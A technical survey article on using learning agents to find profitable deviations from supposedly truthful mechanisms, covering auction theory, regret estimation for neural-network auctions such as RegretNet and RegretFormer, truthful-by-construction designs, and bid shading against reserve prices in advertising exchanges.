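# Learning agents that find profitable deviations from truthful auctions, votes and other mechanisms

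## Truthful mechanisms, and how a learning agent can test them

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. A participant's *type* is their private information, such as what a painting is worth to a bidder or how a voter ranks the candidates. Economists call a mechanism *truthful*, *incentive compatible* or *strategy-proof* when reporting one's type honestly is a best choice.

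Researchers usually use proofs to establish whether a mechanism is truthful, and every proof rests on assumptions, such as that the auction takes place once or that a bidder cares only about the item on sale. Since about 2018, researchers have also tested truthfulness by experiment. They train neural networks and other learning agents to act as a participant and look for a *profitable deviation*, a report or action that leaves the participant better off than honesty would. If an agent finds one, honesty was not the best choice under those rules and against those opponents. A failed search is much less conclusive, because the agent may have searched badly.

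### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder whose highest rival bids 7. An honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a profit of 3. Bids of 8 and 15 win at the same price, while a bid of 6 loses and earns nothing. If the rival instead bids 12, the honest bid earns nothing, as does any other bid below 12, while a bid of 13 wins at a price of 12, for a loss of 2. No bid does better than 10 in either case. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a similar pair of cases and explains that this is because a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, not what they pay. The highest rival bid sets the price, and an honest bid wins exactly when that price is below the item's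 value.

The argument did not depend on how the rival chose its bid, so honesty is optimal whatever the rival bids. Let u(v; b, c) be the value of what a bidder receives minus the payment, when the bidder has value v and reports b and the others report c. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy* incentive compatible if u(v; v, c) ≥ u(v; b, c) for every v, b and c.

*Bayesian* incentive compatibility is a weaker condition. It requires only that honesty be best on average, given the distribution of the other participants' types and assuming that the others are honest. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller gives the item to the higher bidder and charges the winner half of their own bid. Against an honest rival, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b and gains v − b/2 from winning. The expected profit is b(v − b/2), which is largest at b =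 v, so honesty is optimal. But a bidder with value 0.8 who knew that the rival had bid 0.2 would do far better to bid 0.21 and pay about 0.11 than to bid 0.8 and pay 0.40. A learning agent that sees the other bids can therefore beat honesty even in a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which their presence reduces the others' total value. Honest reporting is also a dominant strategy here. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. VCG gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the others could get a total value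 of 9, but with that bidder present they get 5, so the first bidder pays 4. By the same calculation, the second pays 3.

### The gap, and what a search can prove about it

The *incentive-compatibility gap* is the most a participant could gain by departing from honesty:

gap = max over b of u(v; b, c) − u(v; v, c)

The honest report is among the candidates, so the gap is never negative, and in an exactly truthful mechanism it is zero. A report that attains the maximum is a *best response*. The term also applies to the whole strategy that earns a participant the most, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. When the values and rival bids are fixed, as in the formula, the gap is called *ex-post regret*. The regret in "no-regret learning" is a different quantity. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average payoff over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

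A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, has a gap that anyone can work out by hand. The format is common: Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, note that several large exchanges for display advertising had recently switched to it. Suppose the item is worth 0.8 and a single rival bids uniformly between 0 and 1. A bid of b wins with probability b and leaves a profit of 0.8 − b, so the expected profit is

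b(0.8 − b) = 0.16 − (b − 0.4)²

An honest bid of 0.8 earns 0, and the best bid, 0.4, earns 0.16, so the gap is 0.16. If a learning agent settles on a bid of 0.6, it earns 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. This proves that the gap is at least 0.12, but you can't tell from the agent's results alone that it has missed a quarter of the gap.

The figure of 0.12 is a *lower bound from search*. The right-hand side of the equation gives a *certified upper bound*. Since a square is never negative, no bid can earn more than 0.16, including bids that nobody tried. A search can show that a mechanism is open to manipulation, but only a certified upper bound can show that it is nearly truthful, and most mechanisms of practical interest have no convenient formula for one.

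A search over bids can miss profitable deviations because a bidder's payoff jumps at the bid that just beats a rival. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a bidder of value 1 in a first-price auction and a tester who tries only the grid of bids 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the tester finds an average gain of 0.25 where 0.30 is available. If the four rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, every bid on the grid earns nothing, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the auction is truthful, even though a bid just above 0.85 would earn almost 0.15. Balcan and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a grid can miss when rival bids are spread out enough. Adding that bound to the grid's estimate gives an upper limit on the gain from deviating that holds with high probability.

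Published gaps also differ in whether the bidder chooses a bid before or after seeing the rival's. The 0.16 above is the gain from one fixed bid, averaged over the rival's possible bids. A bidder who saw each rival bid first could bid slightly above it whenever it was below 0.8, and would earn 0.32 on average. Balcan and colleagues measure the gap in the first way. Work on auctions designed by neural networks mostly uses the second, ex-post regret averaged over many draws of the bidders' values, so the figures from the two literatures are not comparable.

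### How the agents learn

Gradient search suits rules that the tester can write down and differentiate, such as an auction that is itself a neural network. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, set out the usual procedure. The program draws a number of random misreports, moves each one step by step in the direction in which the bidder's payoff rises fastest, and keeps the best:

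b ← b + η × (slope of u at b), where η is the step size

In the first-price example, the slope at b is 0.8 − 2b. With η = 0.1, a search that starts from 0.7 moves to 0.64 and then to 0.592. If the search stops there, the measured gain is 0.123, but more steps would have moved the bid to 0.4. Stopping early also understates the gain in larger problems. For one auction network that You et al. examined, the usual number of steps found about a third of the gain that a longer search found. The method also needs a payoff with a nonzero slope. Against one known rival bid, every losing bid earns 0, so a search that starts from a losing bid never moves.

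In supervised learning, a program first computes the best deviation in thousands of cases, often by trying every possible report, and a network then learns to predict that deviation using only what a participant would know. For the first-price auction, the examples would pair a value of 0.8 with a bid of 0.4, a value of 0.6 with a bid of 0.3, and so on, and the network would learn to bid half the value. Elections fit this method well because a voter who ranks three candidates has only six possible ballots. The program has already shown that profitable misreports exist, so training the network tests whether a voter with limited information could find them.

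*Reinforcement learning* needs neither a formula nor solutions, only rewards. The agent observes a state, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, so as to collect more in total. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, describes two main families. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in state s, and after each step moves it towards what the agent has just seen:

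Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ the weight on future rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable in proportion to the rewards that followed them. Both methods must sometimes try actions that look worse, and both can be misled by luck. In the first-price auction, a bid of 0.6 earns either 0.2 or nothing, and a bid of 0.4 earns either 0.4 or nothing. After 25 tries of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the true difference. An agent that stops exploring at that point may well keep bidding 0.6.

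Reinforcement learning has an advantage when rewards arrive late, because a deviation may lower the agent's payoff in one round and raise it in the next. *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Thoma, Curry and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up most such tests share. If all the other bidders keep to fixed strategies, an auction over many rounds becomes a decision problem for one agent, and the optimal policy is by definition a best response. To learn it, the agent needs only a simulator of the auction. If the other bidders are also learning, the problem changes while the agent is solving it.

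Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested how close learned responses come to the best possible ones. They combined reinforcement learning with tree search and ran their agents against fixed players in poker and dice games where the exact answer is known. They measured *NashConv*, the sum over players of what each could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Against a poker player that acted at random, the agent found 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds (the betting unit) per game. Against one that always called, it found 1.61 of 2.33, or 69%, so the estimate can be loose even when the opponent is very simple.

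### Where a gap can come from

Designers knowingly make some mechanisms only approximately truthful, because exact truthfulness can limit how well a mechanism performs. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports such a limit for auctions of m items in which each further item adds less to a bidder's value. A truthful mechanism that asks a manageable number of questions about values can guarantee only a share of the best total value on the order of 1/√m, whereas an untruthful one can guarantee a constant share. Nobody knows exactly which truthful auction maximizes a seller's revenue, even for two items and two bidders. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) therefore trained networks to set allocations and payments while pushing ex-post regret towards zero, without guaranteeing that it reaches zero.

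VCG has a similar weakness when the best allocation is too hard to compute. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025), a paper on markets of networked energy devices, notes that VCG generally stops being strictly truthful if the allocation reaches only a share α of the optimum. The gain from misreporting is still limited, because VCG payments make a participant's payoff equal to the total value of the allocation minus an amount that the participant's report cannot affect. If the optimum is W, honesty secures at least αW of total value and no misreport can secure more than W, so the gain is at most (1 − α)W. With α = 0.95 and W = 100, that limit is 5.

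A second-price auction that is truthful on any single day can stop being truthful when it is repeated. Many sellers set a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which they will sell, sometimes separately for each bidder. Honest bidding remains optimal if the reserve is fixed, but not if the seller calculates it from earlier bids. Balcan and colleagues list this reuse of bids among the reasons why VCG loses its truthfulness in practice. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 faces no rival, and the seller sets each day's reserve at half the previous day's bid. A bidder who bids honestly pays 0.40 a day. Bidding 0.50 each day still wins and lowers the price to 0.25. The same problem can arise within a single sale when prices rise over several rounds. Honest behaviour in such an auction is *straightforward bidding*, which means bidding in each round for the bundle that is most profitable at current prices,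 without considering later rounds.

Elections are harder, because no reasonable voting rule is truthful. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any voting rule that picks a single winner without chance or payments, accepts every possible ranking from every voter, and leaves at least three candidates able to win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or, in some situation, some voter can get a preferred winner by misreporting. Suppose the candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Four voters put A first, four put B first, and a ninth ranks C over B over A. A wins the tie if the ninth voter is honest, but that voter can make B win by putting B first. The literature calls this *manipulation*, which *Barriers to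 Manipulation in Voting* treats as a technical term for strategic misreporting.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem establishes that such situations exist. Trained voters can help show how common they are and how much a voter must know to exploit them, which the theorem does not address. The experimenter must first assign each candidate a numerical value, because a ranking alone does not determine the size of a gain. Some rules are strategy-proof when preferences are restricted. For example, when people vote on where along a road to put a facility and each wants it close to home, choosing the median reported location is strategy-proof. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that an impossibility also holds for rules that return a whole ranking, with a proof checked in the theorem prover Isabelle.

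Rules that are truthful on their own can also stop being truthful when participants have outside interests. In the earlier example, a bidder with value 10 faces a rival who bids 12. If that bidder also owns a tenth of the seller's revenue, an honest bid loses the item, sets the price at 10 and earns the bidder 1. A bid of 11.90 also loses, but earns 1.19. A similar problem affected the "incentive auction" in which the United States government bought licences back from broadcasters. Balcan and colleagues object to admirers' description of it as obviously truthful, because many owners held several stations. An owner who keeps one station out of the sale may raise the price of the others. A learning agent that represents a single station would never discover this deviation, because it is profitable only if the experimenter includes the owner's other stations in the agent's reward.

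## Auctions designed by neural networks, and the misreports their tests missed

In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out which truthful auction earns a seller the most from a single item. Nobody has an equally general answer for several items. The best-known learned auction for that case is RegretNet, from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*. Its training includes a search for profitable misreports, and the revenue figures for RegretNet and its successors mean little unless that search is good. In January 2026 You and colleagues showed that the search was inadequate for several of the successors.

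### How RegretNet learns an auction

RegretNet consists of two networks that both take the full table of bids as input. For each item, the allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder wins it and the probability that it stays unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of their expected winnings. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of their winnings.

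This design does not guarantee that an honest bid is the most profitable one. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.5, and an honest bid gives a winning probability of 0.8 and a payment fraction of 0.75. The bidder pays 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30 for winnings worth 0.40, a profit of 0.10. If a bid of 0.4 lowers the probability only to 0.75 and the fraction to 0.7, the bidder pays 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.21 for winnings worth 0.375. The profit rises to 0.165, so the ex-post regret is at least 0.065.

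Training has to remove such openings while keeping revenue high. The program draws batches of values from a known distribution, runs the auction as if everyone bid honestly, and adjusts the networks to reduce

loss = −revenue + Σ λᵢ rᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ rᵢ)²

where rᵢ is bidder i's average ex-post regret, and λᵢ and ρ set the size of the penalty. The penalty weights grow as training proceeds, so the early stages mostly raise revenue and the later ones mostly remove regret.

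To estimate rᵢ, the program searches for each bidder's best misreport by gradient ascent, taking 25 steps for each bidder and each set of values before every update of the auction. It stores the misreports and resumes from them when the same values come up again. The final test uses 10,000 new sets of values, and its search takes 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points.

With one bidder and two items worth between 0 and 1 each, the best truthful auction earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet earned 0.554, with a measured regret below 0.001. It exceeded that optimum only because it was not quite truthful. With two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, it earned 0.878, against 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier family of exactly truthful ones. For two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about nine hours and had a regret below 0.001, while the older method,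 linear programming over a coarse grid of values, took 69 hours and had a regret of 0.019.

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* also proves that, given enough training samples, an auction's average regret on those samples is close to its average regret on new ones. But the theorem applies to exact regret, which is computed from the true best misreport for every sample, and gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find that misreport. Later designs had the same problem. For example, *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) added a penalty for showing job or housing advertisements unequally to similar people, but kept RegretNet's way of estimating regret.

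### ALGnet and RegretFormer

*Auction learning as a two-player game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) found that RegretNet's results depended heavily on how fast the penalty weights grew. An auction for five bidders and ten items earned 4.77 instead of 6.75 when trained on the schedule meant for one bidder and two items. The changing weights also make it hard to compare two auctions. Suppose one earns 1.01 with a regret of 0.02 and another earns 1.00 with a regret of 0.01. With ρ = 1, the first has the lower loss if λ is 0.1, and the second if λ is 10.

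Their network, ALGnet, uses a fixed loss derived from a theorem about auctions with one bidder. Take an auction with revenue P and regret R, and let the bidder choose freely among all its outcomes, with every price cut by a share ε. The bidder now has no reason to lie. The discount is worth most on expensive outcomes, which limits how far the bidder will switch to cheap ones, and revenue is at least (1 − ε)(P − R/ε). The best choice, ε = √(R/P), gives

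revenue without regret = (√P − √R)²

This method turns the auction that earns 1.00 with a regret of 0.01 into a truthful one that earns 0.81, and the auction that earns 1.01 with a regret of 0.02 into one that earns about 0.75. Removing a regret of 1% of revenue this way can therefore reduce revenue by 19%. Rahme and colleagues said that whether the formula extends to several bidders was a major open problem, but they still used −(√P − √R) + R as the loss, and it worked well in practice.

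ALGnet also replaces RegretNet's inner search with a second network, the misreporter, which takes all the bidders' values and outputs a misreport for each bidder. RegretNet searches separately for each set of values. Similar values tend to have similar best misreports, so a network can apply what it learns from one set of values to another. The program updates the misreporter 100 times for every update of the auction. With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's auction earned 5.56 and RegretNet's earned 5.54, each with a reported regret of about 0.002.

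*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) returned to gradient ascent and instead changed the network that runs the auction. Its network, RegretFormer, uses attention layers, the building blocks of language models, so the order of bidders and items makes no difference, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes. The seller sets a *regret budget* as a share of revenue. The program raises the penalty on regret when measured regret is above the budget and lowers the penalty when regret is below. With three bidders, ten items and a budget of 0.1%, RegretFormer earned revenue of 6.12, against 5.59 for a RegretNet trained under the same budget. CITransNet, published by another group the same year, also uses attention layers and adds information about who the bidders are and what the items are.

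Ivanov and colleagues checked whether RegretFormer's extra revenue came from a worse search for misreports, which was possible because the search has to work through the auction's own network. They ran two tests with three bidders and ten items. First, they took misreports that had worked against two other networks, RegretNet and EquivariantNet, and tried them on RegretFormer. Both sets gained 0.00178, less than the 0.00222 that RegretFormer's own search had found. Second, they trained a RegretNet to copy RegretFormer, searched for misreports in the copy and tried those on the original. The gain was 0.00258, hardly more than the 0.00238 from the original's own search. They concluded that the improvement was genuine. The first test can catch at least some underestimates of regret, since it exposed one in an EquivariantNet trained on auctions of ten different sizes.

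All these misreporters can differentiate through the auction. The program has access to every weight in the auction's networks, so it can calculate how a small change in any bid would change the bidder's payoff. It is also given the rivals' bids. A reinforcement learning bidder typically observes only its own value, its bid and the resulting reward.

### Testing the tests

You and colleagues took the published code of four auction networks and measured their regret again. The four had been using very different tests:

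| Auction network | Random starting points | Steps from each | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

RegretNet's test thus takes two million steps for each bidder and set of values, while RegretFormer's takes a thousand. You and his co-authors then tested three of the networks under one another's settings, with three bidders and ten items. They left out CITransNet because it assumes a different distribution of values. The last column of the next table shows what their own guided search found, and the next part of this section explains that search.

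| Regret of | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

RegretFormer's measured regret rose 28-fold, from 0.00517 to 0.144, under ALGnet's settings. It was only 0.0106 under RegretNet's settings, even though they use more starting points and more steps than ALGnet's, so the difference must come from the learning rate.

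A search with a high learning rate can miss a large gain. Suppose that near the best misreport, a bid of 0.3, the gain from bidding b is 0.1 − 50(b − 0.3)². The slope at b is then −100(b − 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, a search that starts at 0.31 moves to 0.21 and then to 1.11, which is outside the range of possible values. With a rate of 0.001, it moves to 0.309, and its distance from 0.3 keeps shrinking by 10% with each step.

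A low rate can move bids too little. Where the slope is 0.5, 300 steps at a rate of 0.001 move a bid by only 0.15, and a search with ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of the regret in RegretNet. So no row of the first table is a safe standard for all four networks. The learning rate probably also explains why the checks by Ivanov and colleagues found nothing. The searches for all the networks in those checks used a rate of 0.1, so they were likely to miss the same misreports.

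Even at a suitable rate, the search can take days. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starting points and 100 steps took 3 hours and found a regret of 0.00015. A search with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps found 0.00524 but took 216.9 hours, or about nine days. The number of steps mattered more than the number of starting points. With three bidders, raising the steps from 300 to 2,000 tripled the regret found, and then raising the starting points from 300 to 1,000 added only about 2%.

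### Changing one bid at a time

Trying every misreport would avoid these choices, but there are far too many. If each item has 1,000 possible bids, a bidder facing ten items has 10³⁰ possible reports. You and colleagues instead try every bid on one item while leaving the other nine bids honest, which takes only 10,000 trials for all ten items. Let rⱼ be the most the bidder can gain by changing only the bid on item j:

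rⱼ = max over bⱼ of u(v; (bⱼ, v₋ⱼ), c) − u(v; v, c)

Here v₋ⱼ stands for the honest bids on the other items, and c for the rivals' bids. The full regret r is the maximum gain over all reports, and these include every report that changes a single bid. So r ≥ rⱼ for each item, and therefore

r ≥ max over j of rⱼ

This holds for every set of values, so it also holds on average. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound averages 0.00217, but ALGnet's own test had estimated the regret at 0.00156. The true average regret on those auctions is at least 0.00217, so the test must have underestimated it, and showing this doesn't require knowing the exact regret.

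The bound is loose when a bidder gains most by changing several bids together, so it won't reveal every failure. With five bidders and ten items, ALGnet's test gave 0.00248 and the bound was 0.00249, but the nine-day search found a value more than twice as large.

Adding up the gains from misreporting each item separately usually comes closer to the true regret than the lower bound does. With two bidders and two items, an exhaustive search of ALGnet found a regret of 0.00072, between the lower bound of 0.00059 and the item-wise sum of 0.00077. But the sum is not an upper bound, because it can miss gains that require misreporting several items at once. Suppose a bidder values items A and B at 0.5 each, and the auction gives a discount of 0.10 if the bids on both are below 0.3, with no other effect. Lowering one bid gains nothing, so the item-wise sum is 0, yet lowering both gains 0.10. The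 sum can also be too high. If lowering either bid were enough to earn the discount, and lowering both earned no more, the sum would be 0.20 and the true regret 0.10. With m items, the sum is at most m times the true regret r, because the gain rⱼ from misreporting a single item cannot exceed r.

The guided search uses the single-item results as starting points for gradient ascent. One starting point combines the best bid on every item, and the others each change the bid on one item. With ten items this gives 11 starting points, which were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 80 points near the combined report, 80 near the honest one and 80 at random. On ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, the guided search found a regret of 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, matching the result of the search that had taken 216.9 hours.

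The search found little more regret in RegretNet than the original test had. With three bidders and ten items the figure stayed at 0.00162, and with five bidders it rose from 0.00472 to 0.00525. ALGnet's regret with three bidders tripled, from 0.00156 to 0.00473. CITransNet's regret, also with three bidders and ten items, rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482. RegretFormer's rose from 0.00517 to 0.366, about 71 times the original figure. The highest of three values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 0.75, so ten items are worth at most 7.5 on average. The auction's revenue was 6.18, which leaves the three honest bidders at most 1.32 between them. A gain of 0.366 is more than a quarter of that.

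A tighter regret budget did little to reduce the regret that the guided search found. With two bidders and two items, cutting RegretFormer's budget from 0.1% to 0.01% of revenue lowered the reported regret from 0.00059 to 0.00004, while the regret found by the guided search fell only from 0.0217 to 0.0183. Training penalises only the misreports that its own search finds, so an auction can meet any budget while still rewarding misreports that that search cannot reach.

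The new regret figures are also lower bounds, since a search can miss the most profitable misreport. This hardly matters for RegretFormer, whose regret is already large. For RegretNet, two different searches agree, which is good evidence of low regret but not proof. It's also unclear how much of the 0.366 a real bidder could gain, since ex-post regret assumes the bidder knows the rivals' bids.

### Auctions that are truthful by construction

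Some designers have avoided the problem by building auctions in which misreporting cannot benefit a bidder. As Wang, Jiang and Parkes explain in *GemNet* (2024), every truthful auction is equivalent to offering each bidder a menu of bundles and prices. The menu may depend on the rivals' bids but not on the bidder's own, and the auction gives the bidder whichever entry is best according to their bid. In a second-price auction, for example, the menu offers the item at the price of the highest rival bid, or nothing at no charge. Because a misreport cannot change the menu, it cannot get the bidder a better entry than a truthful bid would.

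With several bidders, the choices also have to be compatible, because two bidders may choose the same painting if both their menus offer it at a low price. Two early designs avoided this conflict by restricting the kind of auction they handled. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) notes that RochetNet sells to only one bidder and MyersonNet sells only one item.

GemNet handles several bidders and several items. It trains networks that take only the rivals' bids as input and output a menu of at least 300 entries for each bidder. Training penalises menus from which more than one bidder would choose the same item, but a few conflicts remain. Rationing the disputed item would not keep the auction truthful, because a bidder's bid affects the rival's menu and choice, and so would affect the bidder's own ration. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the prices after training. A program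 goes through a grid of possible values and raises the prices of entries that would cause a conflict until the bidder prefers one that would not. This is always possible, since at high enough prices the bidder will choose nothing. The program also leaves a safety margin for values between grid points, based on a limit on how quickly the networks' outputs can change. The finished auction is proven to be exactly truthful for all values.

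For two bidders and two items, the basic version of the price adjustment requires solving 10,000 optimisation problems that average 9,771 seconds each, or about three years in total if they are solved one after another. Few conflicts remain after training, and shortcuts that exploit this reduce the time to about an hour. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, although Wang and colleagues report results with up to eight bidders and up to ten items.

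Affine maximisers are another family of exactly truthful auctions. They work like VCG, but they weight each bidder's value and add a bonus to some allocations before choosing the one with the highest total. They also adjust the payments to match. A network can learn the weights and bonuses, because the auction is truthful whatever they are. Using only this family can reduce revenue, since the best truthful auction may not be an affine maximiser. With two bidders and two items, an affine maximiser called AMenuNet earned 0.863, compared with 0.878 for GemNet. With three bidders and five items, it earned 2.80, about 10% less than GemNet's 3.12.

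It's harder to say how much revenue exact truthfulness costs the seller compared with the regret-based networks. For two bidders and two items, Wang and colleagues list 0.908 as the best revenue from such a network, about 3% more than GemNet's. They warn that its real regret may be higher than the listed 0.00054. Both figures match those that Ivanov and colleagues reported for RegretFormer, and the guided search later found regret of 0.0217 in a RegretFormer auction that earned 0.902. With the tighter budget, RegretFormer earned 0.862, less than GemNet, and was still far from truthful. RegretNet, whose regret stayed low under that search, earned 0.878, the same as GemNet, so exact truthfulness seems to have cost the seller almost nothing, at least in this small auction.

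A designer can also keep a RegretNet and try to prove that its regret is low. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* adapts general methods for verifying neural networks to do this. Verification can be slow even for auctions of a single item. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that checking ten auctions by mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, took 21 to 100 minutes. In the same paper, a RegretNet baseline with a tolerance of 0.0001 for measured regret earned more than both Myerson's auction and a second-price auction on 8 of 12 deliberately difficult distributions.

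Even an auction that is truthful by construction stays truthful only while its networks are fixed. If the seller retrains them on past bids, bidders may gain by distorting those bids, as they may when the seller uses past bids to set the reserve price.

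## Bidders who shade their bids to lower the reserve prices they will face

Advertising exchanges sell space on web pages through tens of billions of automated auctions a day, and many of the same companies bid in them repeatedly. For years, most exchanges used a second-price auction with a reserve price. When sellers calculate the reserve from earlier bids, as they commonly do, bidding truthfully is no longer a bidder's best strategy over many auctions. In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) warned that bidders might respond by *shading*, or bidding less than the item is worth to them. It later turned out that bidders can also gain by overbidding on some items.

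Between 2018 and 2021, researchers based mainly at Criteo, a company that buys advertising space for its clients, worked out how much a bidder can earn this way. They first used algebra, then a neural network trained by gradient search, and finally reinforcement learning.

### How a seller turns bids into a reserve price

*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) describes two ways of giving each bidder a separate reserve. A *lazy* auction finds the highest bidder and then checks whether that bid meets the bidder's reserve. An *eager* auction first discards everyone who bid below their own reserve. Suppose A, B and C bid 7, 5 and 3, and their reserves are 8, 1 and 2. The lazy auction sells nothing, because A, the highest bidder, bid less than 8. The eager auction drops A and sells to B for 3. Both auctions are truthful in a single round, because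 the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. A fast algorithm can find the best lazy reserves from past bids, while finding the best eager reserves is NP-hard.

The best lazy reserve for a bidder is the *monopoly price*, the price that a seller would choose if this bidder were the only customer. It maximises the average revenue r(1 − F(r)), where r is the price and F(r) is the probability that the bidder's value is below r. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average revenue is r(1 − r) and the monopoly price is 0.5.

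The same calculation can be done one bid at a time. The *virtual value* of a bid b is

ψ(b) = b − (1 − F(b))/f(b)

where f is the probability density. It measures what the seller gains on balance by lowering the reserve far enough to accept bids of b. The first term is the extra sale, and the second is the revenue lost on higher bids, which could have faced a higher reserve. With uniform values, ψ(b) = 2b − 1, which is negative below 0.5, so the seller does better to refuse those bids.

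To set reserve prices this way, the seller needs the distribution of bidders' values but sees only their bids. If bidders are honest, the distributions of bids and values are the same. A bidder who plans ahead can change the distribution the seller sees by shading their bids.

### The bidder's long-run problem

Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, describe the bidder's strategy as a rule β that turns each value x into a bid β(x). They assume a steady state, in which the bidder keeps to one rule and the seller knows exactly how often each bid occurs and sets the best reserve for those bids. They also assume that only one bidder is strategic, so the rivals' bids do not react. The bidder's average profit per auction is then

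U(β) = average of (x − h(x)) × G(β(x)), counting only values whose bids clear the reserve

Here G(b) is the probability that a bid of b beats every rival, and h(x) is the virtual value of the bid β(x), calculated from the distribution of bids:

h(x) = β(x) − β′(x)(1 − F(x))/f(x)

The formula uses h(x) in place of the price because, by Myerson's lemma, a bidder's average payment equals the average virtual value of their winning bids. In a single auction, the payment and the virtual value can differ widely.

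If two honest bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, then h(x) = 2x − 1 and G(x) = x, and bids below 0.5 do not meet the reserve. Each bidder's profit is the integral of (1 − x)x from 0.5 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Lowering every bid earns little more than bidding truthfully. A bidder who halves every bid brings the reserve down from 0.5 to 0.25, but the seller still rejects bids on items worth less than 0.5, and the bidder loses more often to the rival. According to the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020), the profit rises only to 0.094. With two rivals instead of one, halving earns less than truthful bidding.

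### Thresholding

Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Thresholding at the monopoly price*, found a better strategy, which requires no knowledge of the rivals. The seller refuses low bids because their virtual value is negative. The bidder can instead choose low bids whose virtual value is exactly zero, so that the seller no longer gains by refusing them. Setting h(x) = 0 gives β′(x)/β(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)), and the solutions have the form C/(1 − F(x)). If the bidder is to bid honestly from the monopoly price r upwards, the two parts must meet at r, so C = r(1 − F(r)):

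β(x) = r(1 − F(r))/(1 − F(x)) for x below r, and β(x) = x from r upwards

With uniform values, the bidder bids 0.25/(1 − x) on an item worth x when x is less than 0.5, which is always more than the item's value. For example, it bids 0.278 on an item worth 0.1 and 0.417 on an item worth 0.4.

If there were no rivals, the seller would earn the same revenue at every reserve p between 0.25 and 0.5. The bidder bids at least p with probability 0.25/p, so the seller would earn p × 0.25/p = 0.25, which is also the most that an honest bidder would bring in. Nedelec and his co-authors assume that an indifferent seller picks the lowest of these reserves, so the reserve falls to 0.25. If the seller would not, the bidder can give the low bids a slightly positive virtual value, which makes the lowest reserve strictly the best. The same adjustment protects the bidder when the seller estimates the bid distribution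 from a sample. With n bids in the sample, the virtual value has to be somewhat larger than 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 bids.

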